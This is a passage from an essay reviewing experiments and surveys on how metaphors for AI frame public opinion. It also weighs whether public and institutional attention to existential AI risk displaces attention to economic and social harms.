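The researchers had first asked 28 other people about a real beast and a real virus. Everyone who imagined a beast loose in a city wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The students' answers about crime followed the same pattern, as we would expect if people carry remedies over from the thing a metaphor names to the problem it describes.

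Four more experiments, with Americans recruited online, varied how people met the metaphor.

| What people saw | People | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several animal or disease phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| One word, in the first sentence | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor, but a request beforehand for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" | 235 | 64% | 65% |
| One word, in the first sentence, then a choice of topics to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
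| One word, in the last sentence, then a choice of topics to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

In the last two rows, "enforcement" means that people chose to investigate the police or prisons rather than schools or the economy. Merely thinking about beasts had no effect, and neither did a metaphor that came after the facts. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use an early metaphor to interpret what they read next. For example, participants read that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which could bring to mind a broken fence or a poor immune system. Amodei's scenario uses the order that had an effect, since the adviser hears about the country before thinking about the dangers.

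When the students underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 3% underlined the metaphor, and most underlined the crime figures. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) reported a similar effect when people picked from a list of policies, and again very few thought the metaphor had been important.

The 2011 paper reported that the metaphor shifted support for enforcement more than party affiliation did. The metaphor's effect was 18 to 22 points in the two online experiments where it worked, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only 8 points. (The 22-point figure comes from the second experiment, after the researchers separated people who wanted more police to deter crime from those who wanted more arrests.) But the paper averaged the party gap over all four online experiments and left the two in which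 the metaphor had no effect out of the metaphor's figure, so the comparison overstates the metaphor's relative effect.

### Four experiments without an effect

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, thought the design left room for other explanations. Every version used a beast or a virus metaphor, so nobody could tell whether the beast had increased support for enforcement or the virus had reduced it. Nobody had asked the participants for their opinions beforehand. Even the one-word version contained other metaphors, such as a city "in good shape" that had to "regain its strength", and these might have influenced the answers.

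Steen and colleagues therefore added a version that called crime "a problem", and versions without the other metaphors. They ran one experiment with 253 people in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 259, 252 and 1,026 people. Participants ranked five policies: more street patrols, longer prison sentences, better schools, more jobs and welfare, and neighbourhood watch programmes.

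The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. The first three were too small to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth was big enough. In the fourth, 53% of people who read "beast" put an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% for "virus" and 56% for "problem".

Reading about crime changed people's minds, whichever word they saw. In two of the experiments, participants also ranked the policies before reading. Steen and colleagues scored each person's top two choices from 0 (both reforms) to 2 (both enforcement). In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards. Similarly, someone who finishes Amodei's essay worried about security may be reacting to the dangers he describes, and might have worried just as much if he had never compared AI to a country.

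### A dispute about neighbourhood watch

Thibodeau and Boroditsky, the original researchers, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), tracing the disagreement to one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people in their earlier research had rated these programmes 59 on average, but new raters in 2014 gave them 37. Steen and colleagues had followed the earlier practice and counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, the largest of Steen's experiments showed a gap of about 5 points in the direction they had predicted, and so did a new experiment with 526 people.

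With the old classification, the combined data from those two experiments showed the opposite pattern, as if the virus metaphor had made people more supportive of enforcement. Classifying one ambiguous policy differently reversed the result. The new ratings are a good reason to reclassify it, but researchers who reclassify answers after seeing the data can also find effects that are not there.

A second new experiment is more convincing because it left out neighbourhood watch. Its 521 participants chose between more street patrols and better schools. Of those who read "beast", 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus". If the metaphor had no effect, a gap of at least 7.6 points would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the result is evidence of an effect, but not strong evidence.

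The same experiment allows a fairer comparison with party affiliation. In it, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap of 22 points. The metaphor's effect was about a third of that gap, while the 2011 paper's estimate was more than twice the difference between the parties.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also defended their original design, arguing that random assignment makes the groups comparable, so researchers don't need to ask for opinions beforehand. They argued that "problem" is not a neutral word either, because raters thought it made crime sound much less severe than "beast" or "virus" did. Both points are right, but it remains unclear which of the two metaphors changes people's minds.

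### How large the effect is

We can learn little about metaphors in general from a disagreement over one text about one invented city. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. Burgers had also worked on the failed replications. Each experiment compared a political message that used a metaphor with one that did not. Steen's four experiments qualified, but the 2011 crime study did not because it had no message without a metaphor.

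A meta-analysis like this one needs a common unit, because one study may use a rating out of 7 and another a choice between policies. The usual unit is an *effect size*, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect size of 0.2 means that the groups' averages differ by 5 points. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

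Brugman and colleagues found an average effect of 0.11, which would be just under 3 points on that scale. With one reader of each version picked at random, the reader of the metaphor would be closer to its message about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the 2015 crime experiment, the gap between "beast" and "virus" is roughly 0.17 on the same measure, and the gap between Republicans and Democrats is roughly 0.5. The crime experiment should show a larger effect than the average study because it compares two metaphors that push readers in opposite directions.

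The average combines two kinds of study that had different results. In 55 studies, researchers varied metaphorical words, for example by describing the euro crisis with phrases such as "under fire" and "losing ground". The average effect was 0.04, or one point out of 100. In the other 36, they varied the idea behind the message, for example by covering an election as a game, and the average effect was 0.22.

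The larger figure may not be due to metaphor alone. A news story that treats an election as a game reports who is ahead, while an ordinary story might report what the candidates would do about taxes, so the two give readers different information. Most comparisons of AI to other actors have the same complication. Amodei accompanies the word "country" with five questions about what the country might do, and those questions could direct readers' attention to security even without the metaphor.

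Brugman and colleagues also found that metaphors affected beliefs, such as who was to blame, more than attitudes, such as support for a policy (average effects of 0.29 and 0.10). They found no clear effect on what people intended to do. These averages may be too high. Studies in journals had an average effect of 0.13, while theses, conference papers and a book chapter averaged 0.05, which suggests that weaker results were harder to publish. But a standard correction for missing studies left the overall average at 0.11.

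### What Americans compare AI to

All of these experimenters supplied the metaphor, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people for their own in *From tools to thieves*. In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 1,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They removed answers that a chatbot seemed to have written and sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups with the help of software. The table shows half of the groups.

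| AI is like a… | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear trend |
| Brain | 10% | No clear trend |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear trend |

None of the 20 groups is a country, a wave of immigrants, a foreign rival or a bureaucracy. Many people thought of AI as something that acts, but they usually pictured a single helper rather than a population. An assistant or a teacher brings to mind the risk of bad advice rather than an invasion. Only the thief, with 57 answers, clearly takes something from other people.

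The share of metaphors that gave AI human qualities rose by 34% over the period. Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to score how warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound, by comparing it with words that people associate with those qualities. Average warmth rose by 41% and average competence fell by 8%. The warmth and competence percentages describe changes in scores that can run from -1 to 1, so they do not mean that 41% more people felt warmly about AI.

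People's metaphors also helped to predict whether they trusted AI. Together, age, gender, ethnicity, survey date and how often people used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human qualities raised it to 21%. The figures for willingness to adopt AI were slightly lower. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less.

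Distrust of AI may lead people to call it a thief, rather than the other way round. Suppose an illustrator learns that a company has trained an image generator on her work. She stops trusting AI, and when a survey asks her for a metaphor, she writes "thief". Persuading her to write "tool" would not restore her trust. Experience can also affect both trust and the choice of metaphor, since someone who gets good advice from a chatbot every day may come to trust it and to think of it as a teacher.

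The method makes this problem worse. The answers included people's reasons, so a typical one compared AI to a wise old friend who "can give very helpful advice". A warmth score for that answer partly measures the writer's opinion of AI, so it is not surprising that it predicts other measures of opinion. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causation from their data, because they did not follow the same people over time. They also note that the metaphor question came before the questions about trust. Writing "thief" may therefore have lowered some people's trust ratings, which would be a real effect of metaphor, but one created by the survey.

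### What the British public and politicians say

*UK Compass* reports on focus groups and a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults. Members of the British public described AI in terms of brains, machines, monsters and fakes, while British politicians and other elites talked about journeys, races and war. The most common elite frame, AI as a journey or a path forward, made up only 2.3% of the public's descriptions. Daniel Stone, who compiled the list of 49 narrative frames, founded Diffusion, the consultancy behind the study. Diffusion studies political messages, so it has an interest in finding that politicians choose the wrong ones, though the pollster YouGov collected the data.

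The difference in vocabulary doesn't establish the study's conclusion that persuasion based on the politicians' metaphors never reaches the public. People can understand and accept a comparison they would never think of themselves. Most Americans in RAND's survey cared about national leadership in AI, even though hardly anyone spontaneously compares AI to a race.

Still, the British results fit poorly with the idea that elite metaphors set the public's priorities. After years of official talk about races and journeys, 74% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 68% thought it would mainly benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations". The focus groups kept returning to who would gain. People seem to have formed these economic and distributional worries without help from politicians' favourite comparisons. They also worried about security, and a third or more were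 extremely concerned about nuclear risk.

The researchers also played five policy messages to respondents, who rated their persuasiveness moment by moment. The most successful messages named someone responsible, a concrete consequence and a remedy. Hopeful messages that named nobody did well at first, but respondents thought less of them on reflection. This gives some support to writers who want sentences to name the company responsible, although the messages differed in their proposals as well as their wording.

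### Randomised tests with AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of human-like language in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They recruited 900 Americans between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half of these readers got articles with human-like wording, and half got the same content in plainer terms. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

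Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. The wording made no substantial difference to their answers. Hou and colleagues used a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit "some effect". Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can provide evidence that there is no effect or only a small one.

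The question about responsibility bears on the complaint that writers leave companies out when they make AI the subject of the sentence. In the human-like version, recommendation systems were "strongly influencing" what people buy, while in the plain version companies used the systems to do it. Participants then ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how much they were to blame in short stories, such as one in which a chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours for a restaurant. Mentioning the companies did not substantially change whom people blamed.

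Another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe, one of which said AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Their views did change substantially, which shows that a single session can change people's minds. They also used more human-like language when they later described a chatbot. Because the articles also contained arguments and predictions, the experiment could not isolate the effect of the comparison with nuclear weapons. As with Addison, reading about a danger mattered more than the choice of words.

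Hou and colleagues had about 360 readers for each wording, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.04, the average for metaphorical words in the meta-analysis. They also point out that a single session cannot show how such language affects people who encounter it every day for years. Two earlier studies they cite, from 2024 and 2025, likewise found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related wording on judgements of AI products.

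A test that came closer to comparing a tool with an agent did find a difference. Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had mental capacities, such as intentions and memory. A second study with 604 people replicated this result and found mixed effects on how much people relied on a model's answers to factual questions.

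These results are compatible. Hou and colleagues changed only the phrasing, while Chen and colleagues built whole videos around each idea, and the meta-analysis found larger effects for ideas than for words. The studies also measured different things. Chen and colleagues measured whether people believe a model has intentions, and the companion video comes close to telling viewers that it does. That belief does not necessarily lead people to think governments should worry more about rogue AI than about wages, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether it does.

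### How to test the country against the immigrants

None of these experiments tested describing AI as a country of geniuses or a wave of immigrants, and none compared describing AI development as a race with describing it as cooperation. In June 2026, Hou and colleagues wrote that few controlled experiments had measured how language affects people's views of AI.

The first two would not be difficult to test. All participants could read the same description of a company about to start 50 million copies of an AI system that outperforms most specialists, works ten times as fast as a person and costs less than the minimum wage. Only the opening would differ. One group would read that this is like a new country appearing on the map, another that it is like 50 million immigrants arriving at once, and a third would get no comparison. Everyone would then divide 100 points of government attention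 between security risks, economic risks and the question of who gains and who loses. If the comparisons work as their critics and defenders assume, the first group should give more points to security risks and the second more to economic risks.

The experiment could also test whether the viewpoint matters more than the comparison. In half of the copies, the news would reach a national security adviser, and in the other half a labour minister. If the points varied with the official but hardly changed between the country and the immigrants, Amodei's choice of an adviser would matter more than his choice of a country. But a job title strongly suggests which answer to give, so the experimenters should expect it to have some effect.

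If participants also chose between remedies, the classification of some remedies would be open to dispute, as it was for neighbourhood watch. A tax on data centres, for instance, could count as a way to slow down dangerous AI or as a way to share its profits. The researchers should ask separate raters to classify the remedies in the same month, and publish the classification before collecting any answers.

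Such an experiment would also need about 1,570 people in each group, or about 4,700 for the three openings, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take only about 390 people in each group. If the standard deviation were 25 points, an effect of 0.1 would move 2.5 of the 100 points from one risk to another. A shift that small is unlikely to change a government's priorities unless opinion is evenly divided or people hear the comparison repeatedly. Asking the same participants again a month later would show whether the shift lasts.

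The public doesn't write AI legislation, so a second sample should consist of officials and legislators' staff. Steen and colleagues note that findings on framing conflict over whether knowing more about politics makes people easier or harder to sway. A few hundred officials would be enough to detect a fairly large effect but not a small one.

The last questions should be about human immigrants. If readers of the immigrant version were more hostile to immigrants than readers of the plain version, that would confirm the moral objection to the comparison, even if the comparison had not changed their views about AI.

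## Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to others

Attention to one risk may not reduce attention to others, because worrying about one danger can lead people to worry about another. Someone who reads that a bridge is unsafe, for example, may start to wonder about the tunnel too. Critics of talk about superintelligence often assume that attention is limited and that one risk gains it at the expense of others. Carvalho thought that fear of killer robots had overshadowed political and economic dangers, and Farrell and colleagues wrote that talk of superintelligent agents distracts from real problems. This tradeoff does apply when someone has to divide 100 points of government attention between several risks, since giving more points to one leaves fewer for the rest.

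*Crowding out* happens when a rise in attention to one risk causes another to receive less attention than it otherwise would have, which may differ from what it received the year before. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 articles about AI and jobs last year and 150 this year, but would have run 200 if a scare about AI-designed viruses had not kept its reporters busy. The scare crowded out 50 articles about jobs, even though coverage of jobs rose. If articles about jobs had instead fallen from 100 to 60 only because unemployment dropped, this would not be crowding out, even if articles about viruses increased at the same time.

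Attention to one AI risk could reduce attention to others in people's minds, in the news or in institutions. Hearing about extinction might make someone care less about biased hiring software. Coverage of one danger might take space and reporters away from another. Legislatures, agencies and funders might devote their hearings, staff and money to one risk, leaving less for others. Each of these effects can occur without the others. For example, voters may worry about several risks while their legislators have time to address only one.

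### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the claim holds for individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

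Participants in each experiment read either five headlines with their opening lines or nothing. One group's headlines warned that AI could be a catastrophe for humanity, another's described immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's described benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

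Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixed two questions, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third used all three measures. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

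| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

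The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible. If they had also reduced other worries, the numbers in the last four rows would be negative, but six of the seven are positive. The only clear effect among them was in the first experiment, where reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of immediate harm.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (P = 0.051). This result deserves some weight, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Calculations from the published figures indicate that the third experiment is compatible with a fall of at most about 0.2 points out of 10 in either the likelihood or the impact of immediate harm.

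In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, and more capable of causing it. They rated the two harms about equally on impact. Bias, misinformation and job losses stayed among their most pressing concerns even after they read about human extinction.

Ratings make this result easier to get, because a person can give every risk a 9. The first two experiments also collected rankings, in which one risk can rise only if another falls, but the article uses the ratings to test the distraction claim. It tests only one direction, so it doesn't show whether stories about bias or jobs make people care less about extinction.

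### Years of coverage and crowded calendars

By February 2024, there had been a year of public warnings about extinction, including the statement that leading AI scientists and chief executives signed in May 2023. Even the group that read no headlines in the experiments had probably seen some of this coverage. The experiments therefore measured the effect of reading five more headlines, and cannot show what people would have worried about if the public debate over extinction had never started.

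Unlike a single session, repeated coverage could also affect which examples come to mind first, which experts people have heard of and which campaigns they join. Someone who joins a group campaigning against superintelligence will spend evenings on it that she could have spent on a trade union, even if she would still rate job losses 9 out of 10.

A longer event can change people's minds more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk that included a conversation presenting both sides. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, with the largest shifts among people who knew least about the subject. People who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and the rise in their estimate does not show whether they became less worried about wages.

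Officials are also limited by their staff's time. A legislator may think biased software is as serious as ever while her only technology adviser spends the month on a bill about frontier models. A survey of her opinions would miss this crowding out, though a record of her adviser's work would show it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, concludes that the headline experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open questions about agendas, funding and regulators. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented social and economic harms less visible.

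### Emails to state legislators

One experiment did test officials. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. The six versions of the email contained a story, expert information or, as a control, only background on the think tank, and each presented AI as an issue of either technological competition or ethics. In an article about the study, they give two examples of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

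The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, so stories worked at least as well as facts even on a technical subject. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email (an invented figure), about 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to a story.

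In both parties, legislators engaged with the ethical emails as much as with the economic ones. This is evidence that officials will listen to more than talk of innovation and rivalry. It is weaker evidence about whether attention to one risk reduces attention to others, because a click takes a few seconds and the researchers did not measure changes in an office's interest in other AI issues. Researchers could test this directly by sending some offices an email about China one week and all offices an email about wrongful arrests the next. If the offices that received the first email engaged less with the second, that would show that attention to competition had reduced attention to ethics.

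Legislators may also respond differently now. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combined a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 with case studies of AI laws. The paper found that AI was at first unusually open to bipartisan cooperation but became more partisan as it was tied to subjects already associated with one party. In 2026, a Republican office might open the email about China, while a Democratic office might open the one about the arrest.

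Jacobson and colleagues also describe "subsystem shopping", in which campaigners present an AI problem as belonging to whichever policy area is most receptive to it. One group might take a bill about algorithms to people who work on insurance, and another might take its bill to people who work on criminal justice. This would reduce crowding out, because a hearing on insurance prices takes no time from a committee that deals with weapons.

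Federal policy gives the critics more support. In *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), Daniel Schiff found that early American AI policy paid a good deal of attention to ethics, but that this attention was partly superficial and absorbed into concern about innovation and geopolitical competition. His article *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* adds that broad ethical statements often failed to become specific policies. So officials could mention fairness more often while still basing their decisions on competition. But Schiff suggests other explanations, such as the technical difficulty of the ethical remedies and agencies' limited powers.

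### Which warnings make people act

Crowding out matters to campaigners because they must decide which danger to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which warnings would make them most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

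Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four random messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as important.

Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk ranked last overall, and its highest rank in any age group was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

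People also responded weakly to inequality, even though they responded most strongly to jobs. This report classes job loss as an economic risk and inequality as a distributional effect, although for someone who loses a job to AI the two may be the same event. Given the gap in responses, a campaign about jobs might win support for retraining but not for taxes on the owners of AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the communications agency Blue State, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public. They regard extinction as a real danger. They plan to build support for regulation through concerns people already have, and they hope this will also lead to protection against the severe risks. Before they presented the survey, they had already argued for this approach on psychological grounds, for example that people avoid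 reminders of death.

They also wrote the messages, and with only three per theme, one weak message can change a theme's average a lot. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Better-written messages might also have raised the score for existential risk.

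The survey cannot show that attention to one risk reduces attention to others, because it scores themes relative to each other, so one can rise only if another falls. A message about extinction could rank last and still move people, just less than a message about their children. The campaign plan also depends on people who respond to a warning about jobs going on to support rules against dangerous AI, which the survey did not test.

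Attention to one risk might increase attention to others, though the evidence is slight. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through three years of warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. If the reports caused the rise, a concrete harm to a few families may have increased interest in regulating AI generally. But people may have been searching only for rules about children and chatbots.

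Worry does not always lead to political action. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work, yet AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies.

### What the news covers

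If talk of extinction had taken over the news, it should have done so in 2023. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported harms from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 25% mentioned economic risks and 7% mentioned existential risks. Another 33% mentioned legal problems and rights, such as privacy and discrimination, while only 2% mentioned the environment. (An article could count in several categories.)

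These figures are approximate. A language model sorted the harms, and it put about 15% of those in a human-labelled sample in a plainly wrong category. Most articles behind paywalls were also missing. Still, economic risks appeared more than three times as often as existential ones, a gap too large for these errors to explain easily. Existential risk did not dominate the coverage, though it may have taken some space from other risks.

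An outlet's politics affects which AI risks it mentions. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers looked more closely at six countries. In the United States, right-wing outlets mentioned malicious use of AI in 43% of articles and socioeconomic or environmental harm in 26%. Left-wing outlets mentioned each in about 36 or 37%. Left-wing outlets worried about AI that spreads far-right content. The malicious uses in right-wing outlets included governments that "make AI woke", so these figures don't show that the right chose security over the economy.

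Coverage of every AI risk can grow at once if AI takes up more of the news. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for words about AI and risk. Articles containing both made up 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 and 7.70%, about 25 times as much, in 2025. If one risk's share of those articles had fallen from half to a tenth over that period, its share of the newspaper would still have grown about fivefold. The additional articles must have displaced other coverage, but that could have been news about banks or oil.

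Shen then matched the recurring topics in these articles to seven kinds of AI risk. Four appeared regularly: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Discrimination, problems in how people interact with AI, and the safety and failures of AI systems did not. Coverage of AI safety therefore did not displace coverage of economic harm in this newspaper, although a business newspaper has its own interests and other outlets may differ.

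### Annual reports, laws and hearings

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify mentions of AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain. The table shows the percentage of reports that mentioned selected risks.

| Risk from AI | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 2.8 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 30.4 | 41.2 |
| Strategic or competitive | 1.7 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 19.6 | 27.4 |
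| Cybersecurity | 0.9 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 17.8 | 25.7 |
| Effects on the workforce | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Environmental | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| National security | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

All ten risks that Jaworski and Sutton tracked became much more common. Companies mentioned the workforce about a third as often as cybersecurity in 2020. The ratio dropped to a quarter in 2024, when mentions of cybersecurity more than quadrupled, and was back at a third in 2025. If cybersecurity had been pushing the workforce out of these reports, the ratio should have kept falling. (The 2020 ratio rests on only a handful of reports.)

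But adding a sentence to an annual report takes almost no effort, and a company can add one about its workforce while giving all its new funding to its security team. Jaworski and Sutton judged that only 4.3% of the 2025 reports discussed AI risk substantively, by describing a specific mechanism and a concrete response.

Laws are a better guide to institutions' priorities. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, used a language model to classify more than 950 laws, proposals and other documents about AI. The documents gave the most coverage to weak governance, attacks on AI systems and lack of transparency. The economic and cultural devaluation of human effort was among the least covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which presents results from the same project, also lists the centralisation of power and environmental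 harm as neglected, and contrasts these subjects with most documents' focus on model safety.

The devaluation of human effort ranked at the bottom of the list, which fits the claim that attention to security and safety crowds out attention to distribution, but the way CSET chose the documents may explain much of this. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the collection typically excludes general laws that affect AI but are not about it. A law to extend unemployment insurance to graduates, or to tax capital more heavily, would do a lot to address AI's effects on incomes, but it would not count. The documents are also mostly American federal proposals, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns. The risks that arise when many AI agents interact ranked just as low, even though they concern safety researchers.

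American states seem to neglect severe but unlikely risks more than everyday harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state AI committees with research papers on how people use computers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers, but the committees gave much less attention to severe, unlikely scenarios. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026), Denford, Dawson and colleagues found that most state AI bills aimed to protect individuals, safeguard information or set up general systems of governance. Someone worried about extinction could argue that everyday harms had drawn state lawmakers' attention away from it.

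Hearings take up legislators' time, one of the scarcest resources, but there is little systematic data on them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Three were about rules and legislation in general, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. None was about jobs, but all were held by the Judiciary Committee, which does not usually handle unemployment. To detect crowding out, researchers would need to track hearings, staff and budgets across all committees for several years.

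### Shared remedies and finite agendas

People who think worries about AI reinforce one another can point to remedies that address several risks at once. An auditor with access to a company's models can check whether they help with biological weapons and whether they discriminate against job applicants. A system for reporting incidents can record both kinds of problem. Campaigners on each issue therefore have a reason to support what the others want. Biden's 2023 executive order covered dangerous models, discrimination, privacy and workers. Arvind Narayanan, who had once believed the distraction argument, said when Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared that he had been wrong. He added that since the order, campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

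Risks that gain attention together can also lose it together. When Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he ended both its protections for workers and its rules for powerful models. Some people in Washington now associate the word "safety" with efforts to make AI politically correct, which hurts campaigners who worry about extinction and have no quarrel with conservatives. Here one concern damages another by association, without taking time or money from it.

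The opposing argument is that institutions have limits that individuals do not. Suppose an agency has 20 people working on bias and 20 on security. If a scare leads the legislature to pay for 30 more security staff, the bias team loses nobody, but without new money its people may have to move to security. The effect on public opinion is the same in both cases, but the scare crowds out work on bias only in the second. Britain's decision to remove bias from the remit of its renamed AI Security Institute looks like a small example, although the government said another part of the department would deal with it.

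Focusing on one risk can also change who decides how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and extinction to take over these decisions, which democratic institutions used to make. The paper argues that even security suffers, because military AI is then not held to the strict standards that governments developed for nuclear and other defence systems. This argument is about institutions, so it is not refuted by a survey showing that the public still worries about bias.

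Attention to one risk is more likely to increase attention to others while governments are still deciding whether AI needs regulation at all, because any scandal helps put AI on the agenda. Once they start writing a law, attention to one risk is more likely to reduce attention to others, because each extra provision brings opponents and delays. If Congress passes only one major AI law in the next few years and that law follows Amodei's November outline, measures on jobs and taxes will have to wait for another bill, even if every member who votes for the law is worried about unemployment.
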